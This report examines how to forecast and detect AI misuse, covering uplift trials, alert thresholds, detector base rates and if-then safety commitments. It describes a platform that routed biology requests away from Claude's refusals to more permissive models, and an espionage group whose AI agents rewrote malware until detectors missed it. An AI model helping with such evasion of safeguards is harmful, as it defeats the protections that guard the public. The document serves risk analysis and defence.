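The novices in this trial still had to use the code themselves, whereas an AI agent can write a program, run it and correct it. In earlier RAND research, novices and even people with some security training found the harder hacking puzzles very difficult, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of these puzzles in under an hour if they can install Claude Code, an AI agent.

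RAND's first result was accurate for chatbots but became misleading once agents were available. A trial's finding should therefore come with a statement of what would make it out of date, such as a new way of using the model, as well as a date. The newer result also makes it riskier to rely on the forum evidence that beginners give up. However, a puzzle has a known solution and no defender, so solving one does not guarantee a successful attack on a company.

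### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

The first large biology trial was OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), intended as a possible "tripwire" for further testing. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. Specialists marked the written answers without knowing who had used AI. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and with 100 people the trial could have detected only very large effects.

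OpenAI also admitted that it did not know how large an improvement would be dangerous. This is the more serious problem for early warning, because a study with more participants could show whether an improvement is real but not whether it is large enough to be dangerous.

Later trials of computer-based work found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one in which Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and the smaller Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 biology novices worked on eight benchmarks. Ten from fields such as English and philosophy took the written tests, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience took the coding tests. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial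 intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests from this result that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

The main evidence on laboratory work is a trial by Active Site, a non-profit. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and no human guidance. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models with the biological safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the internet.

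Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

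So few people finished that the difference would not have been statistically significant even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the other group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Some observers concluded that the real barrier was tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this explanation against the participants' AI conversations and notebooks. In one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that the others had failed at the hands-on work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for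 the hands-on part could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). That is an upper estimate, because people who planned correctly may also have been better at lab work.

Much of the wrong planning came from wrong AI advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so the 2025 novices' failure is a poor reason to expect novices to fail now. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection, since the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of a barrier inexperience still is.

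The Active Site trial occupied four people for more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a reflection by one of the people who ran it (METR, 2026). Four new leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. The proposed solution is to run a trial about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean for real people, and to run the benchmarks on each new model in between. This is reasonable for a model on the provider's own servers, since the provider can tighten its safeguards if a trial's results are worrying. It does not work for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it after release.

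### Setting an alert threshold

Because tests and preparations both take time, an alert has to come well before the danger. If an ability grows at a steady rate, four numbers determine the right alert threshold: the dangerous level, the doubling time, the interval between tests, and the time needed to prepare. The formula is

alert level = danger level ÷ 2^((testing interval + preparation time) ÷ doubling time)

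Suppose that today's models can complete tasks that take a skilled person one hour, that they become dangerous at eight hours, and that the task length they can handle doubles every four months. The company tests every three months and needs six months to prepare its safeguards. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert threshold just after a test and nobody notices for three months, so the threshold must be the length models reach nine months before they reach eight hours. Nine months is 2.25 doublings, which puts the threshold at 8 ÷ 2^2.25, or about 1.7 hours. Models would reach 1.7 hours in three months and eight hours in twelve.

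If the length doubles every two months, it doubles 4.5 times in nine months, and the threshold falls to about 21 minutes, which today's models passed some time ago. The danger is six months away, so preparations have to start now. The table gives the results for other doubling times.

| Doubling time (invented example) | Alert threshold | Months until danger | Latest start for preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
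| 6 months | 2.8 hours | 18 | in 12 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 hours | 12 | in 6 months |
| 3 months | 1 hour | 9 | in 3 months |
| 2 months | 21 minutes | 6 | today |

A company that assumes a doubling time of four months when it is really two will act too late. Suppose it sets the threshold at 1.7 hours. By its next test three months later, models can already handle 2.8-hour tasks, and the company starts six months of preparation with only three months left. It should re-estimate the doubling time after every test and, if unsure, use the shortest plausible one. The growth in coding tasks that Bengio and colleagues report implies a doubling time of under eight months, but that is a past average, and the rate could change.

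Measurement errors also affect the threshold. If users with better tools can get a model to do tasks twice as long as the testers managed, its true ability is one doubling ahead of the measured one. In the four-month example, the threshold then has to fall from 1.7 hours to about 50 minutes, which models have already passed. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, since progress may slow down or the longer tasks may turn out to be harmless.

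Shortening preparation helps more than testing frequently. If the company developed its safeguards in advance and needed only one month to switch them on, it could wait until models reached four hours. METR recommends developing safeguards before any trial shows an urgent need, partly because filters for dangerous biology took months to build.

### Rare behaviour at large scale

A model can pass every test and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it, because some of them will ask in ways no tester tried. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk from a small test. For each test question, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is far too small for the behaviour to appear during the test. If the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can calculate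 its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word.

The questions with the highest probabilities matter more than the average, because a larger set of questions will probably include some with even higher probabilities. Engineers use extreme-value statistics to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, by studying how the highest floods are spread out. Jones and colleagues do the same with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They extend the line to estimate the highest score among many more questions.

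In a hypothetical example, the question most likely to produce the behaviour in a set of 100 does so once in 100 million attempts (10⁸), and the worst in a set of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 (10⁴). Asking ten times as many questions has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 questions will produce the behaviour once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in ten. A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly not have seen it.

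The researchers' forecasts held for up to about a thousand times as many questions as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry. The method assumes that future questions resemble those in the test, so Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test questions from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new data arrive. The assumption is reasonable for ordinary users but doubtful for threat actors, who deliberately look for unusual questions and share the ones that work. For misuse, the forecast is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess.

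### Wrong in both directions

Experts can also forecast by judgement, but in biology their record is poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found in April 2025, within months of the survey, that o3 already had.

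A later panel made the opposite mistake and overestimated how much AI would help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% would with it. The actual figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 8% and 16%.

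Forecasters thus underestimated how fast test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help real people. The two errors push an estimate of overall risk in opposite directions, so the estimate can look sensible even when both parts are wrong. Forecasters should predict separately when a model will reach a score and what people will be able to do with a model that reaches it, and check each prediction against its own result.

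After seeing the trial's results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. These forecasts may be too low, because they assume slow improvement and the reanalysis suggests that better advice alone could make a large difference. The panel also said in advance that a worse result, with 25% of novices succeeding with AI and 5% without it, would raise its median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused outbreak from 0.3% to 0.7%. OpenAI had no such estimate to help interpret its 2024 trial.

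### Until anyone can download it

A provider's safeguards can contain a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. The adaptation buffer is the time between the ability's first appearance and that point. Defenders can use it to repair software or improve other protections. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, gave selected organisations time to secure their software. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

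The lag may shrink even if open-weight developers get no better at catching up. Suppose open-weight models are six months behind in the earlier example, where task length doubles every four months. That puts them 1.5 doublings behind, so they can manage 2.8-hour tasks when closed models reach eight hours. If the doubling time falls to two months and the gap stays at 1.5 doublings, the lag is only three months. Faster progress therefore leaves less time before a dangerous capability first appears, and less time after that before open-weight models have it too.

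A single figure for the lag can also mislead, because it usually describes general ability. In the British fraud study, the most actionable answers came from an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, which had a predicted score of 3.26 out of six when requests sounded innocent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far more capable model, scored 1.45. There was no lag for fraud advice, because whether a model complied mattered more than how capable it was. The lag is more likely to give protection in difficult biology or hacking, where small models fail. Evaluators could measure the lag for a particular test by recording when a closed model first reaches the alert threshold and when an open-weight model without safeguards does.

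Some developers instead ask whether a new model would add to the danger from models that people can already get. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial of whether a new model, Beam, gave novices more help than its rival Kimi K3 in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Participants with Beam scored lower, but there were too few of them for a statistically significant result. The comparison is reasonable, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally helpful one is available. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase in help can look small while the total keeps growing. Adding a third group with no AI would show how much the models help in total.

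## Checking whether a signal predicts serious harm

A signal closely linked to serious harm can still be nearly useless as a warning, because very few users are dangerous. Before relying on a detector, a test score or a count of minor incidents, an analyst has to work out how often it would be wrong.

### One dangerous account in ten thousand

A detector's sensitivity is the share of dangerous accounts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags by mistake. Neither number tells an investigator how likely a flagged account is to be dangerous. That is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, and it also depends on the base rate, which is how common dangerous accounts are among all those examined:

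positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector flags 90% of the dangerous accounts and only 1% of the harmless ones. That amounts to 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the 10,089 alarms are correct. The table shows what would improve this result.

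| Invented case | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 100 | 9,999 | 1% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| A second, independent check with the original rates | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Original detector, used only on 1,000 suspicious accounts that include all 100 dangerous ones | 90 | 9 | 91% |

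Catching every dangerous account hardly helps, because false alarms still far outnumber correct ones. Adding a second check misses nine more dangerous accounts but helps a great deal overall, though only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original detector. If both checks tend to mistake security professionals for hackers, and the second clears only half of the accounts that the first wrongly flagged, about 5,000 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of alarms are correct. Two classifiers that read the same conversation will probably share many mistakes. A payment record or a tip from another company is more likely to be independent of the original detector.

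Investigators like to start from a lead because it raises the base rate before the detector runs, as the last row shows. Even so, a suspicious population can be mostly harmless. Anthropic examined 30 days of biological research activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful ends.

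### A doubling that nobody can see

A detector too inaccurate to judge individual accounts can also fail to show whether misuse is growing. If the number of dangerous accounts in the example doubles to 200, the detector flags 180 of them, along with 9,998 harmless accounts. The total number of flagged accounts rises by less than 1%, from 10,089 to 10,178.

Chance could easily hide a small increase in dangerous accounts. If each of a million harmless accounts has a 1% chance of being flagged in a given month, the total number of flags will typically differ from its average by about 100. A tiny change in the detector could also hide the increase, since raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.01% adds another 100 false alarms. Flags can just as easily rise when nobody has become more dangerous. If an update raises the false-positive rate to 1.2%, total flags go up by about 20%.

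The second check makes the trend visible. The number of accounts that fail both checks rises 45%, from 181 to 262, while that total typically varies by only about 11 by chance. A provider without a second check could have investigators examine a random sample of flagged accounts every month. In a sample of 1,000, they would expect to find about nine dangerous accounts before the doubling and 18 after it. With counts that small, the difference could be due to chance, so they would need a larger sample or several months of data before drawing a conclusion.

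### Slips, leaks and explosions

Because serious harm is rare, another approach is to count minor events, which are common enough to show a trend. Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, made this idea famous in 1931 when he proposed that for every accident with a major injury there are 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. He drew these proportions as a triangle. People have since taken the triangle to mean that minor and major accidents have similar causes, so a company with fewer minor accidents should also have fewer deaths. If AI misuse worked this way, an analyst could estimate how much serious harm was coming by counting petty scams and amateur hacks.

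*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) summarises the criticism of both Heinrich's numbers and his reasoning. His original data are not available, so nobody can verify his ratio. Researchers who looked for a fixed ratio in healthcare found no evidence of one. One critic argued that fatal accidents often happen without any minor ones first. Studies of whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes have reached opposite conclusions.

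National figures also seem to contradict the triangle. EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle* reports that recordable incidents at American workplaces fell from 8.5 per 200,000 working hours in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, yet 5,190 workers died in 2016, the most in eight years. This comparison is a little unfair because it compares a rate with a count. If more people are working, more will die even if each is as safe as before.

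The best-known counterexample is the March 2005 explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City. Workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which spouted from a stack and formed a vapour cloud. The cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. According to the official inquiry, CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the refinery's very low rate of personal injuries had misled BP about the danger of such an accident. In July 2004, the site had reported its "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP chief executive. Six days before the explosion, the site's manager told supervisors that safety performance in early 2005 might be the best ever.

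Other measures were getting worse. Between 2002 and 2004, incidents in which the refinery failed to contain its materials rose by 52%, from 399 a year to 607. The stack itself had produced eight serious releases of flammable material in earlier years, and neither BP nor the previous owner had investigated them. BP recorded the containment failures but did not use them to manage the site. Incentives seem to have contributed. The refinery completed 95% of its process safety tasks on time in 2002 but only 79% in 2004, and the responsible manager said the decline followed after this measure was removed from the bonus formula.

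A small event can warn of a large one if the two share causes. Leaks and explosions can both result from corroded pipes, faulty instruments and neglected maintenance, whereas tripping on a staircase has different causes. Management at Texas City was watching the wrong small events, so the accident is a poor argument against watching small events in general. Hindsight makes the choice of what to watch look easier than it was, but a refinery manager could have known beforehand that leaks of flammable material matter.

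### What 27,446 mines show

Yorio and Moore tested the triangle on a much larger scale. They used records from 27,446 American mines between 2000 and 2012 to check whether nonfatal incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there the next. At first sight, they did predict deaths. Each additional permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death the following year by 6.63. Each injury that led to missed working days multiplied them by 1.10, each less serious reportable injury by 1.19, and each reportable incident without an injury by 1.08.

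Much of this was due to mine size. Larger mines have more accidents of every kind because more people work there. When Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked and the other types of incident, the figure for disabling injuries fell from 6.63 to 1.37. The figures for the two middle categories both fell to 1.01 and were not statistically significant. They conclude that reducing minor incidents should reduce deaths, but by an unknown proportion. This slightly overstates the evidence, since better management could reduce both.

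Incidents without injuries remained significant, at 1.02, but ordinary injuries did not. About three-quarters of these incidents were unplanned falls of rock from the roof or face of the mine. Yorio and Moore suggest that such incidents have more in common with fatal accidents than many injuries do, though they call this idea speculative. A rock fall that hits nobody could easily have killed someone. This fits the lesson from Texas City that how an event came about can matter more than how much harm it did.

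For AI misuse, the closest equivalent of the rock fall is probably a case in which a safeguard failed and the model gave dangerous help, even if no harm followed. Refused requests are less informative because they show how many people tried something, not whether the safeguards would stop a capable person. Refusals also increase with the number of users, much as injuries increase with the size of a mine.

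Small scams can warn of large ones because both have the same causes, but serious biological misuse may have no smaller precursor that shares its causes. We would learn almost nothing about a trained team with a laboratory and a plan from a thousand questions about poisons that curious people asked a chatbot. A long period without incidents is also poor evidence that the risk is low. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), set up after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, warned that time without an accident does not necessarily mean that all is well and can make people complacent.

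### From many small attacks to one large one

When small and large events come from the same process, statisticians can estimate how often to expect large ones by extending a curve of past event sizes beyond the largest one observed. Forecasts of rare model behaviour use a similar method. The estimate depends on how quickly the curve falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large events are rare but still far more common than in a bell curve.

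Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, applied this method to 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They wanted to know whether the record of smaller attacks would have led us to expect one as large as the attack on New York on 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people in their data. They removed that attack from the data, so the largest remaining one was a 2007 bombing in Iraq that killed about 500 people.

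One curve that fits attacks with at least ten deaths is a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to x^−1.4. Each tenfold increase in x makes such attacks about 25 times rarer (10^1.4). Of all attacks with at least ten deaths, roughly one in 25 would kill at least 100 people and one in 600 at least 1,000. If the pattern were instead thin-tailed, with attacks becoming 25 times rarer for every additional 90 deaths, the share that kill at least 100 would be the same, but fewer than one in a quadrillion would kill at least 1,000.

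With the power law, the chance that any given deadly attack would be as large as the one on New York came out at about one in 37,000. The chance of at least one such attack among all 13,274 is then

1 − (1 − 1/37,000)^13,274 ≈ 0.30

To allow for chance in which attacks occurred, Clauset and Woodard drew 10,000 random samples from the record, fitted the curve to each and averaged the results. They also tried other curves. A log-normal curve gave 11%, a stretched exponential 19%, and a power law with a flexible starting point 35%. They could not tell from the data which curve was right. Each estimate also had a margin of error, and the 90% interval for the flexible power law ran from 18% to 67%.

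The estimate is good evidence that the attack was not a freak event, but it is much weaker as a forecast. For 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack of that size at 19–46% if the number of deadly attacks stayed near 2,000 a year, at 4–12% if it fell to 400, and at 64–94% if it rose to 10,000. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the number of attacks, which the method does not predict. One decade also could not have tested the forecast for 2,000 attacks a year, since a decade with no such attack was the more likely outcome under all three curves.

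The calculation also assumes that attacks are independent and that the process behind them does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, notes that other statisticians questioned the independence assumption when the journal invited comments. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone. Clauset and Woodard write that it would be foolish to believe the assumptions in a strong sense. One good point in favour of the assumptions is that the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8% between 1999 and 2006, even though the number of deadly attacks rose 20-fold, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

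AI could break the assumption of a stable process in a way that is hard to notice. Suppose it helped attackers slightly more with large attacks than with small ones, so that the exponent changed from −1.4 to −1.2. An attack that killed at least ten people would then be about three times as likely to reach the size of the attack on New York. Analysts would need records of roughly 150 to 200 new attacks with at least ten deaths to detect this change with any confidence, and a warning system should not have to wait for that many.

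Extrapolation is therefore most useful for harms that have many recorded cases and arise from a fairly stable process, such as losses from fraud or ransomware. Even there, it mainly provides a baseline for noticing change. There is almost no data to extrapolate from for biological attacks because, as Clauset and Woodard point out, they have been rare at every size.

### How signals wear out

A signal that passes every check today may fail next year because the people it is meant to catch can adapt to it. The crudest signal is a user's statement that they want to hurt people. Anthropic observes that openly malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, since a more capable one would hide it behind work that looks legitimate. A detector that depends on stated intent will be best at catching the people who are least likely to succeed. It may still be worth having, since unsophisticated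 people can do harm, but it is of little help in finding the most dangerous users.

The number of blocked requests can fall while the work behind them continues, as one of Anthropic's biology cases shows. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers then changed it to send biology requests to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a request Claude would normally refuse reached Claude. Later research documents described the changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, and such research can help in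 developing vaccines.

Automation can further shorten the time a signal stays useful. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. Defenders used to gain some time whenever they learned to recognise a tool, because the attackers had to rebuild it by hand.

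Signals also become less useful when many people start to produce them, as is happening with activity inside breached networks. Anthropic no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable guide to who is behind it, and describes a lone French-speaking activist who used AI to get inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations. Harmless users can weaken a signal in the same way. If the detector in the invented example flags agents that run unattended for hours, and the share of harmless accounts using such agents rises from 1% to 10%, false alarms increase to about 100,000 and fewer than one alarm in a thousand is correct.

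That kind of decay is easy to notice because the number of alarms rises. Adaptation by offenders is harder to see. If the 100 dangerous users learn to avoid the detector and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 45%, total flags drop only from 10,089 to 10,044, a change too small to notice. The provider therefore has to measure sensitivity separately, for example by having testers imitate the latest methods of real offenders.

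A provider can also use tips from outsiders to estimate its detector's sensitivity, the share of operations it flags. Anthropic first learned of a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic through such a tip, from the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner. If outsiders report 20 operations in a year and the detector had already flagged 12 of them, its sensitivity is around 60%. This assumes that the operations outsiders find are as easy to detect as the rest, which is doubtful, but a fall from 60% to 30% would still be a reason to look for a new signal.

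### Tests for a proposed indicator

Anyone who proposes an indicator should be able to answer a few questions about it, preferably before seeing the results.

1. What would prove it wrong? "Misuse is growing" can hardly fail. A prediction that reported losses from romance scams will rise by half within a year can.
2. How many of its alarms would be correct at a realistic base rate, and could the available staff check them all? How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one costs.
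3. Would the thing that makes the small event more common also make the large one more common? If nobody can name such a cause, the indicator may be another count of staircase accidents.
4. Is it a rate, measured in the same way each time? CSB makes this point about refineries, whose incidents are comparable across sites only when expressed per hour worked. An AI provider could report flags per million conversations from an unchanged detector.
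5. Does it predict better than something trivial? In the mines, hours worked accounted for most of what the injury counts had seemed to predict. An indicator of misuse should at least do better than the number of users.
6. Does the evidence of harm come from somewhere else, such as bank or police records? The correlations in Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts do not meet this standard.
7. Does it still work on people who know about it? Testers can find out by reading the published description of the indicator and then trying to avoid setting it off.

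## Deciding when a warning justifies action

An indicator that passes all these tests still only changes the estimated probability of harm. Someone then has to decide whether that probability is high enough to justify spending money, delaying a product or turning customers away. They rarely have proof before the harm begins.

### The basic rule

A measure is worth taking if

probability of the harm × loss if it happens × share of the loss prevented > cost of the measure

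Suppose a new kind of fraud would cost its victims $1 billion and a $20 million measure would halve the loss. The measure would save $500 million if the fraud occurred, so it is worth taking when the probability of the fraud is above 20 ÷ 500, or 4%. An official who waited until the probability passed 50% would be using a threshold more than 12 times too high.

Delay raises the probability needed to justify action. If the measure starts late and prevents only a fifth of the loss, it saves $200 million and the threshold rises to 10%. A probability of 6% would have justified acting at the beginning but no longer does.

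Waiting can be sensible if officials learn enough in the meantime. Suppose a measure costs $20 million and would prevent $500 million of a possible $1 billion fraud loss if taken now. A free study could establish for certain whether the fraud is coming, but by the time it finished, the measure could prevent only $200 million. If the probability of fraud is 6%, acting now gains $10 million on average (0.06 × 500 − 20). Waiting gains $10.8 million (0.06 × (200 − 20)), because officials spend the $20 million only if the fraud is coming. At 10%, acting now gains $30 million and waiting gains $18 million. The two options are equal at 6.25%, and above that, acting now is better than waiting for even a perfect study. Real studies are neither free nor perfect, so in practice the break-even point is between 4%, where acting now breaks even if there is no study, and 6.25%.

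Officials can use the rule even when nobody knows the probability, because the threshold depends only on the other three numbers. If experts' estimates range from 5% to 30%, all of them are above the 4% threshold, so officials can act before the experts agree on a figure. Small steps have lower thresholds. A $1 million measure that prevents 5% of the loss is worth taking when the probability is above 2%, so at 3% an official could take it and start preparing the larger one.

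A warning too weak to justify banning an account can still justify reviewing it. For individual accounts, the relevant probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged accounts that are dangerous. The hypothetical detector from the previous section flags 10,089 accounts, of which 90, or about 0.9%, are dangerous. Suppose that banning a dangerous account prevents $10,000 of harm and that banning a harmless one costs its owner $500. Banning every flagged account would prevent $900,000 of harm but cost innocent users about $5 million. Paying reviewers $20 to check each account, and banning only the dangerous ones, would cost about $200,000 and prevent the same harm if the reviewers judged correctly.

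Whoever decides also has to count other people's losses. Suppose a provider would pay for the whole $20 million measure but would itself lose only $100 million from the fraud, through lawsuits and departing customers. Its own threshold is then 40%, so it could correctly calculate that a 30% probability doesn't justify paying for the measure if it counts only its own losses.

### Enough time to act

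A worthwhile measure can still come too late. The lead time has to be longer than the total time needed to decide on the measure and carry it out. Anthropic's report on the Telegram bot for romance scammers preceded the automated dating apps by about eight months at most. If an app store had taken three months to agree on a response and six to build it, it would have finished a month late. A late measure may still limit the damage, but the delay reduces the share of the loss it prevents.

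Building a safeguard may take months whatever anyone does, but an organisation can do much of the deciding before the warning arrives.

### Promises made in advance

If-then commitments are one way to decide when a warning justifies action. The developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

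Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise someone on making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months. If the model's advice would give this person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice and that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain a copy of the model. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even store it. Nobody can safely test for this capability directly, so evaluators use easier tasks and set an alert threshold some way below the dangerous level.

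People who disagree about whether or when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on a promise to add safeguards if it does. Those who think it is a year away expect the safeguards soon. The promise is also acceptable to people who think the capability will never arrive, because they expect to pay for little more than testing.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. All 12 described safeguards for released models. Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's policy had two levels. If a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, it reached the "High" level, and OpenAI had to have safeguards ready before releasing it. If it could, for example, enable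 an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, it reached "Critical", which also required safeguards during development.

A company can rewrite a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he saw them as prototypes for regulation. They have partly become regulation, since California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Karnofsky also suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause that applies if a competitor without such commitments comes close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is understandable, but it weakens the commitment most when competition is most intense.

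*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more critical. It argues that someone writing such commitments in 2020 might have promised a pause if AI showed deceptive behaviour, that models have since done this or nearly done it, and that companies should therefore pause now. Nobody made that promise, and it is easy to invent suitable ones in hindsight. But people get used to signs that would once have alarmed them, which is a good reason to write the signs down beforehand.

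Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments are a poor fit for risks that build up over many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better. Fraud is one example, and METR's list of the threats that the 12 policies cover does not include it. There may never be a single capability that makes the risk of fraud unacceptable, so banks and providers would do better to update their loss estimates regularly and apply the basic rule each time.

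### Capability or risk?

Researchers at SaferAI, which produced the hacking scenarios discussed earlier, object that company policies track capability rather than risk. If ten times as many attackers get access to a model, their formula gives ten times the expected harm, even though the model's test scores stay the same. A very capable model with good safeguards, however, may add little risk. A threshold defined only by capability also doesn't specify how much risk the company is willing to impose on others, so outsiders cannot judge whether it is set at the right level.

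Some policies already consider risk as well as capability. Google DeepMind defined its first threshold for biological and similar weapons partly by the additional harm expected compared with a world without generative AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define risk tiers by capability. Adding estimates of risk is optional, so a company can comply with this requirement without estimating how much harm it expects.

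A more practical reply is that capability is easier to measure than risk. SaferAI's own study showed that risk estimates can vary widely, and a company that could choose between them might choose the convenient one. Companies have less room to do this with test scores. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) also thinks the best hope of reducing risk fast enough may be to release early versions of risk management and improve them, as companies do with AI products.

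These replies justify starting with capability thresholds but not keeping them fixed. A company could use a test score as the trigger and choose that score using a risk model. It would then recalculate the trigger whenever another part of the formula changed, for example when criminals began sharing software that lets them attack many more targets.

### Biology without proof

In biology, companies have had to act on a danger they could neither confirm nor rule out. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the company's first strong protections against biological misuse, although it had not established that the model was capable enough to need them. Safeguards at the time were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known weapons. Sophisticated users were less of a concern because, according to Anthropic, tests had clearly shown that the 2025 models were far from being able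 to give them meaningful help with dangerous research.

By September 2026, Anthropic could no longer offer that reassurance. Its current models can assist with a range of complex scientific work, and it wrote that "the evidence is no longer certain". It gave recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological questions with both harmful and beneficial uses. Anthropic decided that the lack of good evidence that the models were safe was enough to justify these safeguards, even though tests had not proved the models dangerous.

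The decision is easy to defend under the basic rule because the possible loss is large. Karnofsky cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic would reduce economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Suppose a restriction on AI models costs $1 billion a year in lost research and business, and would prevent a tenth of a loss that size. The restriction is worth taking if the yearly probability of such a loss is above about 0.07%. No existing test of a model could rule out a probability that small.

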